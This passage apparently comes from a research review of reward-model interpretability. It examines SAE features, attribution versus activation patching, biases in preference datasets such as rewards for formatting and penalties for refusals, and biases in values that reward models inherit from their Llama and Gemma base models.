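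Disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the formatting result. Noise would have pulled Normal accuracy towards 50 per cent, but it fell by only one point. Noise also could not have raised Hard accuracy well above 50 per cent. The pairs contain the same words, so the selected features must respond to markup or to something that changes with it. The score therefore very probably depends on features that detect markup, though it is less certain that they detect only markup, given what happened to Tulu 3. Suppressing ten equally active features unrelated to formatting and, separately, rebuilding the activations without removing anything would help to settle this. Rebuilding a single early layer already changed scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average.

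The causal evidence is weakest for BiasReducer's named attributes. When Liu and colleagues edited the head along the direction that the decoder assigns to a coordinate, scores on the three benchmarks rose by only about half a point each. A single edit along the covariance direction gained 6 to 16 points, but that direction includes everything that tends to increase with the coordinate in ordinary answers. If longer answers are also more thorough, the length edit penalises thoroughness too. Removing the supervision from natural differences tests the names more directly, because the coordinates then hardly follow their attributes. The gain on the Hard part of RM-Bench fell only from 8.3 points to 7.1, while the gain on JudgeBiasBench fell from 6.9 to 2.8. Most of the improvement on RM-Bench therefore did not require the coordinate called "length" to represent length.

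## Whether internal attributions identify what causes the score

Attribution can rank every component of a reward model in seconds, while intervening on each one takes far longer. Anyone deciding which components to suppress therefore needs to know whether the two methods pick out the same ones. Nadaf compared them on two open reward models in April 2026, in a single-author preprint that introduces the reward-lens software library, and found almost no agreement.

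One of the models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, has an ordinary reward head. The other, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, scores each answer on 19 objectives, and a separate network weights each objective based on the prompt. For each model, Nadaf used about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench, with 200 each on helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 on verbosity.

### One term for each sublayer

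Each transformer layer adds to the residual stream twice, once from an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and once from its MLP. At the final token, the vector h is therefore the token's embedding e (its initial vector) plus everything the sublayers have added:

h = e + (a₀ + m₀) + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (a₃₁ + m₃₁)

Here a and m are the attention and MLP outputs of the 32 layers. Substituting this sum into the reward head gives

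score = w·e + (w·a₀ + w·m₀) + … + (w·a₃₁ + w·m₃₁) + b

This splits the score into 65 terms and a constant. If w·m₃₁ is 2, the last MLP adds two points directly to the score. Subtracting the rejected answer's terms from the chosen answer's shows how much each sublayer contributes directly to the preference.

The sum is not quite exact, because Llama models normalise h before it reaches the head. Normalisation divides h by a measure of its size, which differs from answer to answer, and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Nadaf leaves this step out of the projections and calls the resulting inconsistency small.

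The same algebra applies to SAE features. If an SAE rebuilds h as a sum of directions dᵢ with coefficients zᵢ, plus a constant vector c, then

score ≈ z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + w·c + b

Each feature has a fixed alignment with reward, w·dᵢ, which a researcher can compute without running the reward model. Multiplying this alignment by the feature's activation gives its contribution, so a feature with an alignment of 0.02 and an activation of 30 adds 0.6 points to the score. Nadaf has not yet run this analysis, which could show whether a few features account for most of the score.

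The formula works only for an SAE on the last layer. Features in earlier layers also affect the score through the sublayers above them, and their alignment leaves that out. Riggs and *SteerRM* both report that SAEs reconstructed late layers poorly. SARM avoids the problem by placing the reward head directly on the SAE's features.

### When the preference becomes visible

To see where in the network a preference appears, Nadaf projected the residual stream onto w after every layer and took the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. The table gives the depth at which this difference first reached half its final value, as a fraction of the whole network, with the standard deviation across pairs. It also gives the average size of the final difference:

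| Pairs | Skywork, depth | Skywork, difference | ArmoRM, depth | ArmoRM, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, the preference appears in the projection about nine tenths of the way through the layers, but it may form earlier. The projection measures only the final token's activation along w, so an earlier layer could hold the preference at another token or in another direction. A later layer would then only move it to where the reward head can read it.

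Nadaf attributes the earlier and more variable depths in ArmoRM to its 19 objectives, but they could also come from the measurement. ArmoRM has no single reward direction, so the library uses the plain average of the 19, while the model weights them differently for each prompt. The ArmoRM depths are also in exactly the same order as the sizes of the final differences, from correctness (smallest and earliest) to safety (largest and latest). Noise would produce this order, because a random fluctuation reaches half of a small difference sooner than half of a large one, but four averages are too few to settle which explanation is right.

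The attributions assign most of the reward signal to the end of the network. In each of the six combinations of model and dimension that Nadaf lists, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs. In Skywork, the two or three MLPs before it were among the top ten nearly as often.

However, these rankings vary little with the dimension being scored. In Skywork, any two of the four dimensions share at least nine of their ten most frequent contributors, and in ArmoRM they share six to eight. A list that is almost the same for safety and verbosity shows where in the model the score is produced, but not what in the response raised it.

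### Directions for agreement and confidence

To get closer to what the models reward, Nadaf took pairs of texts that differ in one property, such as agreement with the user, and averaged the differences between their last-layer activations. In Skywork, the "agreement" direction had a cosine similarity of 0.34 with w. That is far more than chance would give in 4,096 dimensions, but only about 12 per cent of the squared length of w lies along that direction. The similarities for the other five directions ranged from 0.25 for hedging to 0.32 for verbosity. In ArmoRM, none exceeded 0.08.

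Nadaf then added different amounts of each direction to the activation. Skywork's score rose in a straight line, by about one point per unit of the agreement direction, which the paper treats as strong evidence that the model represents agreement linearly. But Nadaf added the direction just before a linear reward head, where almost any direction, even a random one, would give a nearly straight line. The slope should be proportional to the cosine similarity, and for all six directions it is between 2.8 and 3.0 times that similarity. The experiment therefore adds very little information beyond the similarities.

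The labels are also uncertain. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet the directions labelled with them point towards higher reward to about the same degree (0.26 and 0.25). Perhaps Nadaf's positive examples had something else in common, such as being better written.

A separate set of bias tests gives partly contradictory results. The library scores two versions of an answer that differ in length, confidence, formatting, sycophancy or repetition, and reports Cohen's d, the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences:

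| Bias | Pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 |
| Confidence | 2 | −2.08 | +2.40 |
| Formatting | 2 | −0.95 | +0.91 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | −5.82 | −11.92 |

Skywork gave lower scores to longer and more confident answers, although adding its verbosity and confidence directions raises the score. It also penalised sycophancy while rewarding the agreement direction. Nadaf suggests that it rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery, which may be right, but two pairs are not enough evidence to establish this.

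With two pairs, d depends mostly on how similar the two differences are. Differences of −1.0 and −1.4 give a d of −4.2, while −1.0 and −3.0 give −1.4, even though the average penalty is larger in the second case. Repetition had only one pair, so its d came out as infinite. Nadaf calls these figures directional and recommends at least 30 pairs per bias. The formatting result shows why more pairs are needed. *SteerRM* reports a much larger test in which a Skywork reward model was far more accurate when the right answer had the better formatting, which suggests that the model rewards formatting.

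### Attribution and patching rank components differently

For the causal test, Nadaf patched the 64 sublayers one at a time, from the rejected answer into the chosen one, and ranked them by the change in score. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between this ranking and the ranking by attribution, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order:

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
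|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

If attribution predicted the effect of patching well, these correlations would be strongly positive. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), but patching them had almost no effect. The largest patching effects were in the first two MLPs and the first attention sublayer (30.31, 11.53 and 6.09 points).

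A toy network shows how such a disagreement can arise. Component E sends a signal to components A and B but writes nothing to the score itself. A writes 3E, and B writes max(0, 3E − A), so B supplies whatever A fails to. With E at 1, removing one component at a time gives:

| Removed | A writes | B writes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

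Attribution assigns all three points to A and none to E, yet removing A leaves the score unchanged and removing E eliminates all three points. Both results are correct, because attribution measures which component writes the points, while removal measures how the score changes without a component. Removing the component with the highest attribution would therefore not lower this score. Testing only single removals would also miss that A and B together are essential.

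Nadaf's low correlations don't show that gradient-based attribution fails, because Nadaf tested attribution by direct projection onto w, which counts only what a component itself adds to the score. In the toy network, gradient-based attribution, which Riggs used to shortlist features, would give E its three points because the gradient follows E's influence through A and B.

### What the patches measured

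Nadaf's explanation of the results is much the same as what happens in the toy network. Late MLPs can be replaced because parallel paths compensate, while nothing later can make up for the loss of an early layer. This cannot be the whole explanation, because no sublayer comes after the last MLP. Its output goes into h and then to the reward head, so no later sublayer can change its output when the last MLP is removed, as B does when A is removed.

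Replacing the last MLP's output at the final token should change w·h by exactly the difference in attribution between the two answers. If the 5.60 points are that difference, the patch should have had an effect of 5.60, but its effect was almost zero.

The cause may be that the software copies activations by position, from the first token to the end of the shorter text. Suppose the chosen answer ends at token 300 and the rejected one at token 200. The patch replaces the outputs at tokens 1 to 200 and leaves token 300 unchanged. The score is read from token 300, so patching the last MLP has no effect, however much that MLP contributes. If the rejected answer is longer, the patch reaches the final token, but with an activation from the middle of the rejected answer. The paper does not give the lengths of the answers, so this explanation is likely but not established.

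Copying by position could also produce the negative correlations. A change to an early layer at tokens 1 to 200 can reach the final token through the attention sublayers of all the later layers, while a change to a late layer can pass through only a few. Patching effects should therefore tend to shrink with depth, regardless of which responses the model scores highly. Direct contributions were largest in the last layers, so the two trends together would give a negative rank correlation even if no component compensated for another.

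The effects in early layers are also hard to interpret. The first MLP processes each token almost in isolation, so replacing its output combines one word's embedding with the processing of whatever word occupies the same position in the other answer. Later layers then work on garbled text. The effect of 30.31 points is almost five times the average score difference between chosen and rejected helpfulness answers. A patch that transferred only the preference should change the score by roughly the difference between the two answers, so this one probably put the model in a state that neither answer produces.

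Any task that requires reading the text depends on the first layers, so a large effect from patching them may have nothing to do with preferences. One control would be to patch in activations from a different answer that the model scores equally highly. If the score changed as much, the effect would not be specific to the preference. The library can also flag patched activations that lie far from ordinary ones, but Nadaf reports no results from this check.

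On the Skywork correctness pair, the largest effects came from the attention sublayers of middle layers 11, 9 and 14, and ranged from 13 to 16 points. These sublayers may carry information about correctness, but their effects also exceed the average difference for correctness, which is 4.5 points.

Each of the six correlations comes from a single pair, the first in its dimension. Three have p-values below 0.05, but these assume that the 64 sublayers of one network are independent observations, and they don't measure how the correlation would vary across pairs. One extreme component can also change the result. On ArmoRM's correctness pair, the Pearson correlation is 0.42, while the rank correlation is 0.125.

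The sample was presumably small because patching all 64 sublayers took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with ten seconds for attribution. Thirty pairs in one dimension would take around 15 hours. A better test would also use answers of equal length that differ in only a few words, so that each position in one answer has a counterpart in the other. Many patching studies of language models do this. The test would also compare final-token attributions with patches at the final token alone.

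Nadaf advises users of the library to explore with attribution and then validate important claims with patching. The experiment behind this advice is weak, but the advice is sound because the toy network alone proves that direct contribution and causal effect can differ. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, also lists activation patching as the "gold standard for causal attribution". But patching only shows that a particular replacement changed the score. Researchers still have to show that the replacement changed the preference and not the legibility of the text.

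### Whether an SAE feature does what its label says

Decomposing the score into SAE features instead of sublayers would show what each term represents, but only if the feature labels are accurate. The best evidence on this comes from general language models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took 500 concepts per test from the public catalogue of feature labels for Google's Gemma models, the same catalogue SparseRM used for its labels. It tested whether a method can detect a concept in a text and whether it can steer the model to include that concept in its answers.

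The simplest competitor, difference in means, averages the activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. The methods that needed training data had 144 synthetic examples per concept. Detection is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Steering runs from 0 to 2 and combines the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the request:

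| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its catalogue label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The SAE feature whose label names the concept detects it poorly, but choosing the feature with labelled examples instead raises detection from 0.695 to 0.917. So a suitable feature usually exists, but the label often points to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. This problem directly affects SparseRM's reading of its four catalogue labels, and it may also affect the labels that GPT-4o wrote for SAFER and SARM.

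Even 0.917 is only 0.003 above the 0.914 from counting words. A language model wrote the test texts, and a few typical words may be enough to identify the concept in such texts.

How well a feature detects a concept can differ from its causal effect when steered, much as attribution differs from the effect of removal in the toy network. Linear probes are among the best detectors but steer worse than SAE features. Using labelled examples to choose a feature makes detection much better but steering slightly worse. A researcher who finds a feature that reliably detects flattery in a reward model's activations has therefore not yet shown that it changes the score for flattery.

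An SAE feature could have an accurate label and still push the score for a reason that the label doesn't mention, because each feature has two directions. The encoder direction determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to make SAE features better and more stable, notes that researchers detect concepts with the encoder and steer with the decoder, and that it is not obvious which is the feature's true direction. Labels usually come from the texts that activate a feature, so they describe the encoder direction, while the reward alignment w·dᵢ uses the decoder direction.

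Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute part of the *AxBench* verdict. They labelled features using Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball", looking for features active in posts with a given tag and inactive elsewhere. They also adjusted the steering strength separately for each feature. Features chosen this way steered almost as well as LoRA, a common form of light fine-tuning, but less well than prompting. Most of the benefit remained when they skipped the advance check of how each feature affects the model's output, so matching features to labelled data was enough to find features that change the output.

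This is encouraging for labels that someone has checked against data. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches per forum and dropped rare tags, which favours common topics that an SAE is likely to have learned. A developer auditing a reward model can't choose concepts that way, since the audit has to cover sycophancy whether or not the SAE has a good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, which makes it more useful for research than for products.

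### Comparisons with simple probes

SAEs might still be worth using if their features helped with difficult data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page. They compared classifiers trained on SAE features with five ordinary methods trained on raw activations, and made the tasks harder with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test texts unlike the training texts.

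For normal conditions, scarce data and unbalanced classes, they tested whether someone who already has the ordinary methods would gain anything by adding SAEs to the options and picking whichever does best on validation data. On average, adding SAEs brought no gain. Under normal conditions, the SAE classifier did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result on test data fell slightly. With wrong labels or unfamiliar texts, validation data would mislead, so they compared the classifiers directly. The SAE version often did worse on unfamiliar texts.

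Choosing features by contrasting two groups of texts, as SAFER and SparseRM do with answers, can select features that seem unrelated to the task. In one example, the task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", and the eight features that best separated the classes included one labelled as objects and materials related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature about living rooms improved performance on unfamiliar texts.

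SAEs looked promising for finding spurious correlations and faulty datasets, which is what researchers want from them in reward models, but Kantamneni and colleagues then got similar results with simple methods. They list Riggs and Brinkmann's study as one of the few in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, but note that each of those studies examined a single example and that their comparisons varied in rigour.

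The evidence from reward models themselves is mixed. SparseRM was no more accurate with its chosen feature directions than with the whole raw activation, which fits these results. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* found that features were more accurate than raw activations for detecting edited answers, but its raw-activation classifier was given only the difference between the two answers. Neither result concerns the main use of SAEs in reward models, which is to suggest causes that nobody had thought of.

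### Features that do not replicate

For an SAE to suggest causes reliably, a second SAE trained on the same reward model should suggest roughly the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose report a problem with this in their 2026 conference paper, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. Jørgensen and Hansen cite it to support the point that an SAE's list of features is not guaranteed to be complete. Barez and colleagues list instability between training runs as a failure mode of SAEs, along with duplicated features and features that split or absorb one another. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of using interpretability for safety.

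The instability of SAE features weakens negative findings more than positive ones. If ablating a feature changes the score in the predicted way on new texts, and ablating a random feature of similar activity does not, the result holds for that direction even if another SAE would divide the activations differently. But a developer who searches one SAE for a sycophancy feature and finds none has learned little, because a second SAE might contain one. Training several SAEs and keeping the features they share, as Marks and colleagues did with pairs of SAEs, makes positive findings more reliable, but it can also discard a real feature that only one SAE learned.

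## Whether the rewarded features come from annotators or from pretraining

When a reward model rewards the wrong feature, the cause may be the labels, either because annotators preferred that feature or because the answers they preferred happened to contain it. The reward model may also have inherited the bias from the language model it was built from, which was already biased before training on any comparisons. Relabelling or filtering the data would fix a fault in the labels. A bias from the base model might remain, and fixing it could require a different base model or much more preference data.

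A feature in a finished reward model looks the same whether it came from annotators' preferences or from pretraining, so most studies of internals cannot determine its origin. The URL features that Riggs found were a partial exception, because a count of strings in the HH data showed that annotators had usually rejected the answer with the link.

### Finding features in the preference data

Movva and colleagues look for such patterns without deciding in advance what to count. For each preference pair, they use a general embedding model from OpenAI to compute a text embedding of each answer (a vector that summarises the text's content), then subtract one embedding from the other. An SAE expresses this difference using 32 features, about four of which are active for a given pair. The method therefore analyses the preference data rather than the internals of a reward model.

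A feature's value is positive if the first answer has more of the property and negative if the second does. GPT-5 describes the feature after reading five pairs with large values, and a smaller model then uses the description to judge 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues drop features whose values don't correlate significantly with those judgements. About 20 of the 32 features remain in a typical dataset. The average correlation is only 0.33, so the descriptions are rough.

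The last step is a regression of the label on each feature:

P(first answer preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ keeps a preference for long answers from being mistaken for a preference for the feature. For readability, Movva and colleagues convert β into the change in an answer's chance of winning.

A dataset's measurable preferences are the ways in which its paired answers differ, and a developer can list them before paying for any labels. If both answers in every pair recommend cheap hotels, labels can't show whether people would rather have luxury ones. Expressed preferences are the differences that predict which answer annotators chose.

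Annotators for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. The answers in PRISM came from 21 language models and differ mostly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. The answers in Community Alignment came from one model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and they differ in what they recommend. A reward model trained on PRISM would learn much less about choosing between different recommendations, however careful the annotators were.

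### What annotators preferred

The other five datasets are LMArena (votes by users of a public site that compares chatbots), HH, Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference mixture for Tulu 3. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

On average, the features predicted the preferred answer with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Movva and colleagues report that the features achieve 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84 per cent of the full embeddings' improvement. Together these figures imply that the embeddings achieve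 about 80 per cent of the reward model's improvement. The features therefore miss about a third of that improvement, and more of the shortfall comes from the embeddings than from the SAE.

These are some of the features with the most bearing on reward models. The third column gives the change in win rate in percentage points, and the last gives the share of pairs in which the feature occurs:

| Dataset | Property of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
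|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses Markdown headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 | 10% |

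The datasets reflect conflicting preferences. HH annotators preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests, while LMArena users voted heavily against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH. Developers often train on mixtures of such datasets, and a standard reward model cannot represent the disagreement.

The HH result on uncertainty helps explain the penalty Riggs found for "I don't know", which the counts of that phrase explained only weakly. Uncertainty and deflection in general occur in nearly a quarter of the pairs, so a reward model has far more opportunity to learn to penalize them.

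In the examples that Movva and colleagues read, sustainability had nothing to do with what the user had asked. This may explain the sustainability result better than political preference does, since 75 per cent of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Even if each label is right, a reward model could learn to penalise the subject everywhere. The dataset therefore needs pairs in which sustainability is relevant, rather than new labels for the existing pairs.

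Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may correlate with people's choices without causing them. They add that a model can still learn such spurious features from the data.

They also compared an SAE with a system that reads examples, a version of the comparison that Riggs and Brinkmann's post lacked. The system, Inverse Constitutional AI, has a language model read preference pairs and propose principles that explain them. Across five datasets, 43 of the SAE's 50 top features predicted the labels significantly, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles missed LMArena users' preferences for unsafe answers and for Markdown. On PKU-SafeRLHF, though, eight principles and four SAE features stayed significant when both sets went into the same regression.

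### Relabelling a thousand pairs

A pattern in the labels shows what a reward model could learn. Movva and colleagues tested whether changing the labels changes the reward model. They trained one reward model on LMArena pairs, then trained others after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest.

On the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25 per cent, accuracy rose from 8.9 per cent with the original labels to 46.2 per cent with 1,000 of them swapped. Scores on the other parts stayed within the original model's margin of error. Since the base model and the remaining pairs did not change, the original model's tendency to score safe answers low must have come largely from the labels. The reported results don't include swapping 1,000 random pairs, but random errors would hardly move a model from far below chance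 to far above it.

What the swapped pairs taught is less certain. The refusal feature occurs in 16 per cent of LMArena pairs, yet when a language model looked for explicit refusals, it found them in only 8.8 per cent. So in nearly half of the pairs with the feature, neither answer plainly refuses. (Movva and colleagues ran this search to test another feature. After they filtered out every pair with an explicit refusal, users still voted against answers that avoided sexual content.)

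It is also unclear what the benchmark measures. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches RewardBench 2 for surface features that separate chosen answers from rejected ones. A language model reads examples without their labels, proposes patterns and writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A statistical test then keeps the patterns associated with one label, if the association also holds on a separate part of the data.

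An odds ratio measures the association. If people chose 80 of 100 answers with a pattern and 50 of 100 without it, the odds of being chosen are 4 with the pattern and 1 without it, so the ratio is 4. For apologetic refusals in the safety part of RewardBench 2, the ratio was 161, and the pattern predicted the label with a precision of 1.00. Presumably the label is "chosen", in which case practically every answer with such an apology was the right one. A reward model could therefore get those comparisons right by rewarding apologies, without recognising any harm. The relabelled LMArena model may have partly learned to do this, and its score on this benchmark would not distinguish that from recognising harm.

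The patterns differ across the other subsets of RewardBench 2. In the Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest patterns involved length, formatting or structure rather than particular words, and they were mostly associated with rejected answers. Length still had an odds ratio of 2.0 in the ties subset, which is meant to be neutral. Markdown headers mattered in the factuality subset. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the tests.

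The search did not use a reward model, so it shows which shortcuts are available on the benchmark, not which ones a model uses. The difference is large in practice, as Ravuru and Srivastava found with ordinary text classifiers. They trained two pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then edited ten suspicious patterns out of the texts and measured how the predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six, consistently across three training runs. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, had no clear effect on either model, though with only 27 edited examples the test could have missed an effect.

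BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same labels, so the shortcuts a model learns must depend partly on the pretrained model it starts from.

### Scoring every one-word answer

For reward models, the evidence on this question comes from a method that needs no access to internals. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Because the search is exhaustive, researchers don't have to guess which words will matter.

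Two of the ten reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model ranked variants of "love" highest, followed by "wonder" and "hope", while the Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma model's lowest-ranked words were slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's lowest-ranked items were mostly fragments of computer code.

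Christian and colleagues then tested whether the base model, developer, size and RewardBench leaderboard position predicted how similar the ten models' rankings were. Each factor did on its own. With all four together, leaderboard position accounted for nearly everything, and the effect of the base model was not significant at the 5 per cent level. A stepwise procedure kept leaderboard position, with a coefficient of 0.69, and the base model, with a coefficient of 0.05. But base model and leaderboard position were correlated, with three of the four Gemma models in the top five and all six Llama models between tenth and twentieth, so ten models are too few to separate the two influences.

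They also found that reward models tend to give higher scores to more common words. After controlling for how positive or negative each word is, they found a significant effect in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question and in eight for a question about the worst thing. They suggest that the effect comes from pretraining, in which common words are by definition more probable. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and annotators may also prefer common words.

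More worryingly, reward models can rank names for groups of people lower than humans do. Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of Wikipedia topics. "Black people" ranked around 200th of more than 7,000 topics for the users, but 6,591st on average for the reward models. The users are not a representative sample, but the gap is large.

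Christian and colleagues suspect that names of groups appear disproportionately in rejected answers, and that training on harmlessness therefore teaches reward models to avoid them. This fits another of their results. When they searched for the worst-scoring short sequences, "Jews" appeared in low-scoring answers to both the question about the greatest thing and the question about the worst, so the reward model was apparently penalising the mention itself. They did not count these words in any training data, so the source of the penalty remains a conjecture.

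### Different base models, same preference pairs

The follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), greatly strengthens the case that the rewarded features come from the base model. It uses the same ten reward models but 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The team used a psychological dictionary, rather than picking out words by eye, to sort words into agency (achieving one's own goals, as in "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships with others, as in "love" and "friends").

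On the positive questions, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative questions, as expected if they reflect what the models score as good. The effects were moderate (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

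The results for a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less consistent. The difference for words about care reversed on the negative questions, but the differences for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity did not. For those words, the base model seems to affect how well they score regardless of the question, which is hard to describe as a value.

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models themselves when they compared the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model give to 82 nouns from the dictionary. It appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions, which are the usual starting point for reward models, and the original pretrained versions. The pretrained result matters because instruction tuning often includes preference training, so a difference found only in the tuned versions could have come from some other group of annotators.

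They also treated the difference between the two language models as a reward. The log ratio of two models' probabilities is the same quantity that serves as the implied reward in DPO, but it is dominated by junk. A token with a probability of 10⁻¹² under one model and 10⁻⁹ under the other has a log ratio of 6.9, though neither model would ever produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the log ratio by the average probability:

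score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

The junk token now scores almost zero, while a word whose probability goes from 0.1 to 0.4 scores 0.35. With Gemma as p and Llama as q, "Freedom" scored highest in the shared vocabulary, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above Markdown's double asterisk. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models tested.

The finished reward models could still differ for some other reason, because their developers made many separate choices. So Christian and colleagues trained their own from the small Llama and Gemma models, using identical settings and preference pairs. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 steps, and stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. The models had moved towards each other. The Gemma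 model's scores rose for words like "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while the Llama model's rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy".

Both reward models were trained on the same labels, so the labels cannot explain the remaining gap. When a second dataset was used, with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the amount of data mattered more than its source, and the gap became small at around 100,000 pairs. This result suggests that for Llama and Gemma, enough data can greatly reduce the bias, which Christian and colleagues describe as surprisingly durable. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

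The reward models that put "love" and "freedom" first also kept a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings. Christian and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the network instead of all its weights. Training every weight might remove the leaning sooner, but they did not try it.

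Movva and colleagues object that it is unclear how results from one-word answers carry over to realistic prompts. Their distinction suggests why this matters. Ordinary preference pairs probably contain few answers that differ only in whether they praise freedom or love, so the data may hardly measure this preference, and training would then do little to change what the reward model inherited from its base model. Where answers differ in most pairs, as in formatting, the labels might override the base model much faster. In 2025, Christian and colleagues found similar vocabulary when they searched longer answers, but they ran the two- and three-token searches on a single Gemma-based reward model and so could not use them to compare base models. A direct test would score pairs of equally good full-length answers, one stressing independence and the other closeness to other people.

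### Which origins are established

Researchers have traced only two influences to their source by changing either the labels or the base model and holding the other fixed. Reward models trained on LMArena gave safe answers low scores, and relabelling the data lessened this, so the effect comes largely from the labels. Llama and Gemma reward models still differed over agency and communion when the labels were identical, so that difference comes from the base models.

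The evidence is weaker for the HH reward model's penalties on URLs and uncertainty. The labels are the likely source because they contain both patterns, but nobody has retrained the model on altered pairs to test this. The source of the score for misplaced thanks is less clear, since Riggs doubted that the data contained anything like it.

The low scores of group names and the preference for common words each have a conjectured explanation, but neither explanation has been tested. The Skywork pairs are available, so someone could count how often group names appear in rejected answers. Christian and colleagues have also published reward models saved during training. If the scores of group names fall during training, the labels are probably responsible, and if they are low from the start, the base model probably is.

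The reward for formatting may well come from both annotators and pretraining. LMArena users prefer Markdown, and so do the annotators of several other datasets. But the double asterisk was the token that most distinguished Gemma from Llama before any reward training. In the 2025 study, the small Gemma-based reward model scored "LOVE" at about 4.6 and the same word between double asterisks at about 9.0. Training both base models on LMArena pairs, once with the original labels and once with labels balanced for formatting, would show how much each source contributes. If much of the bonus remained with balanced labels, developers would need to correct the finished reward model as well as clean the data.
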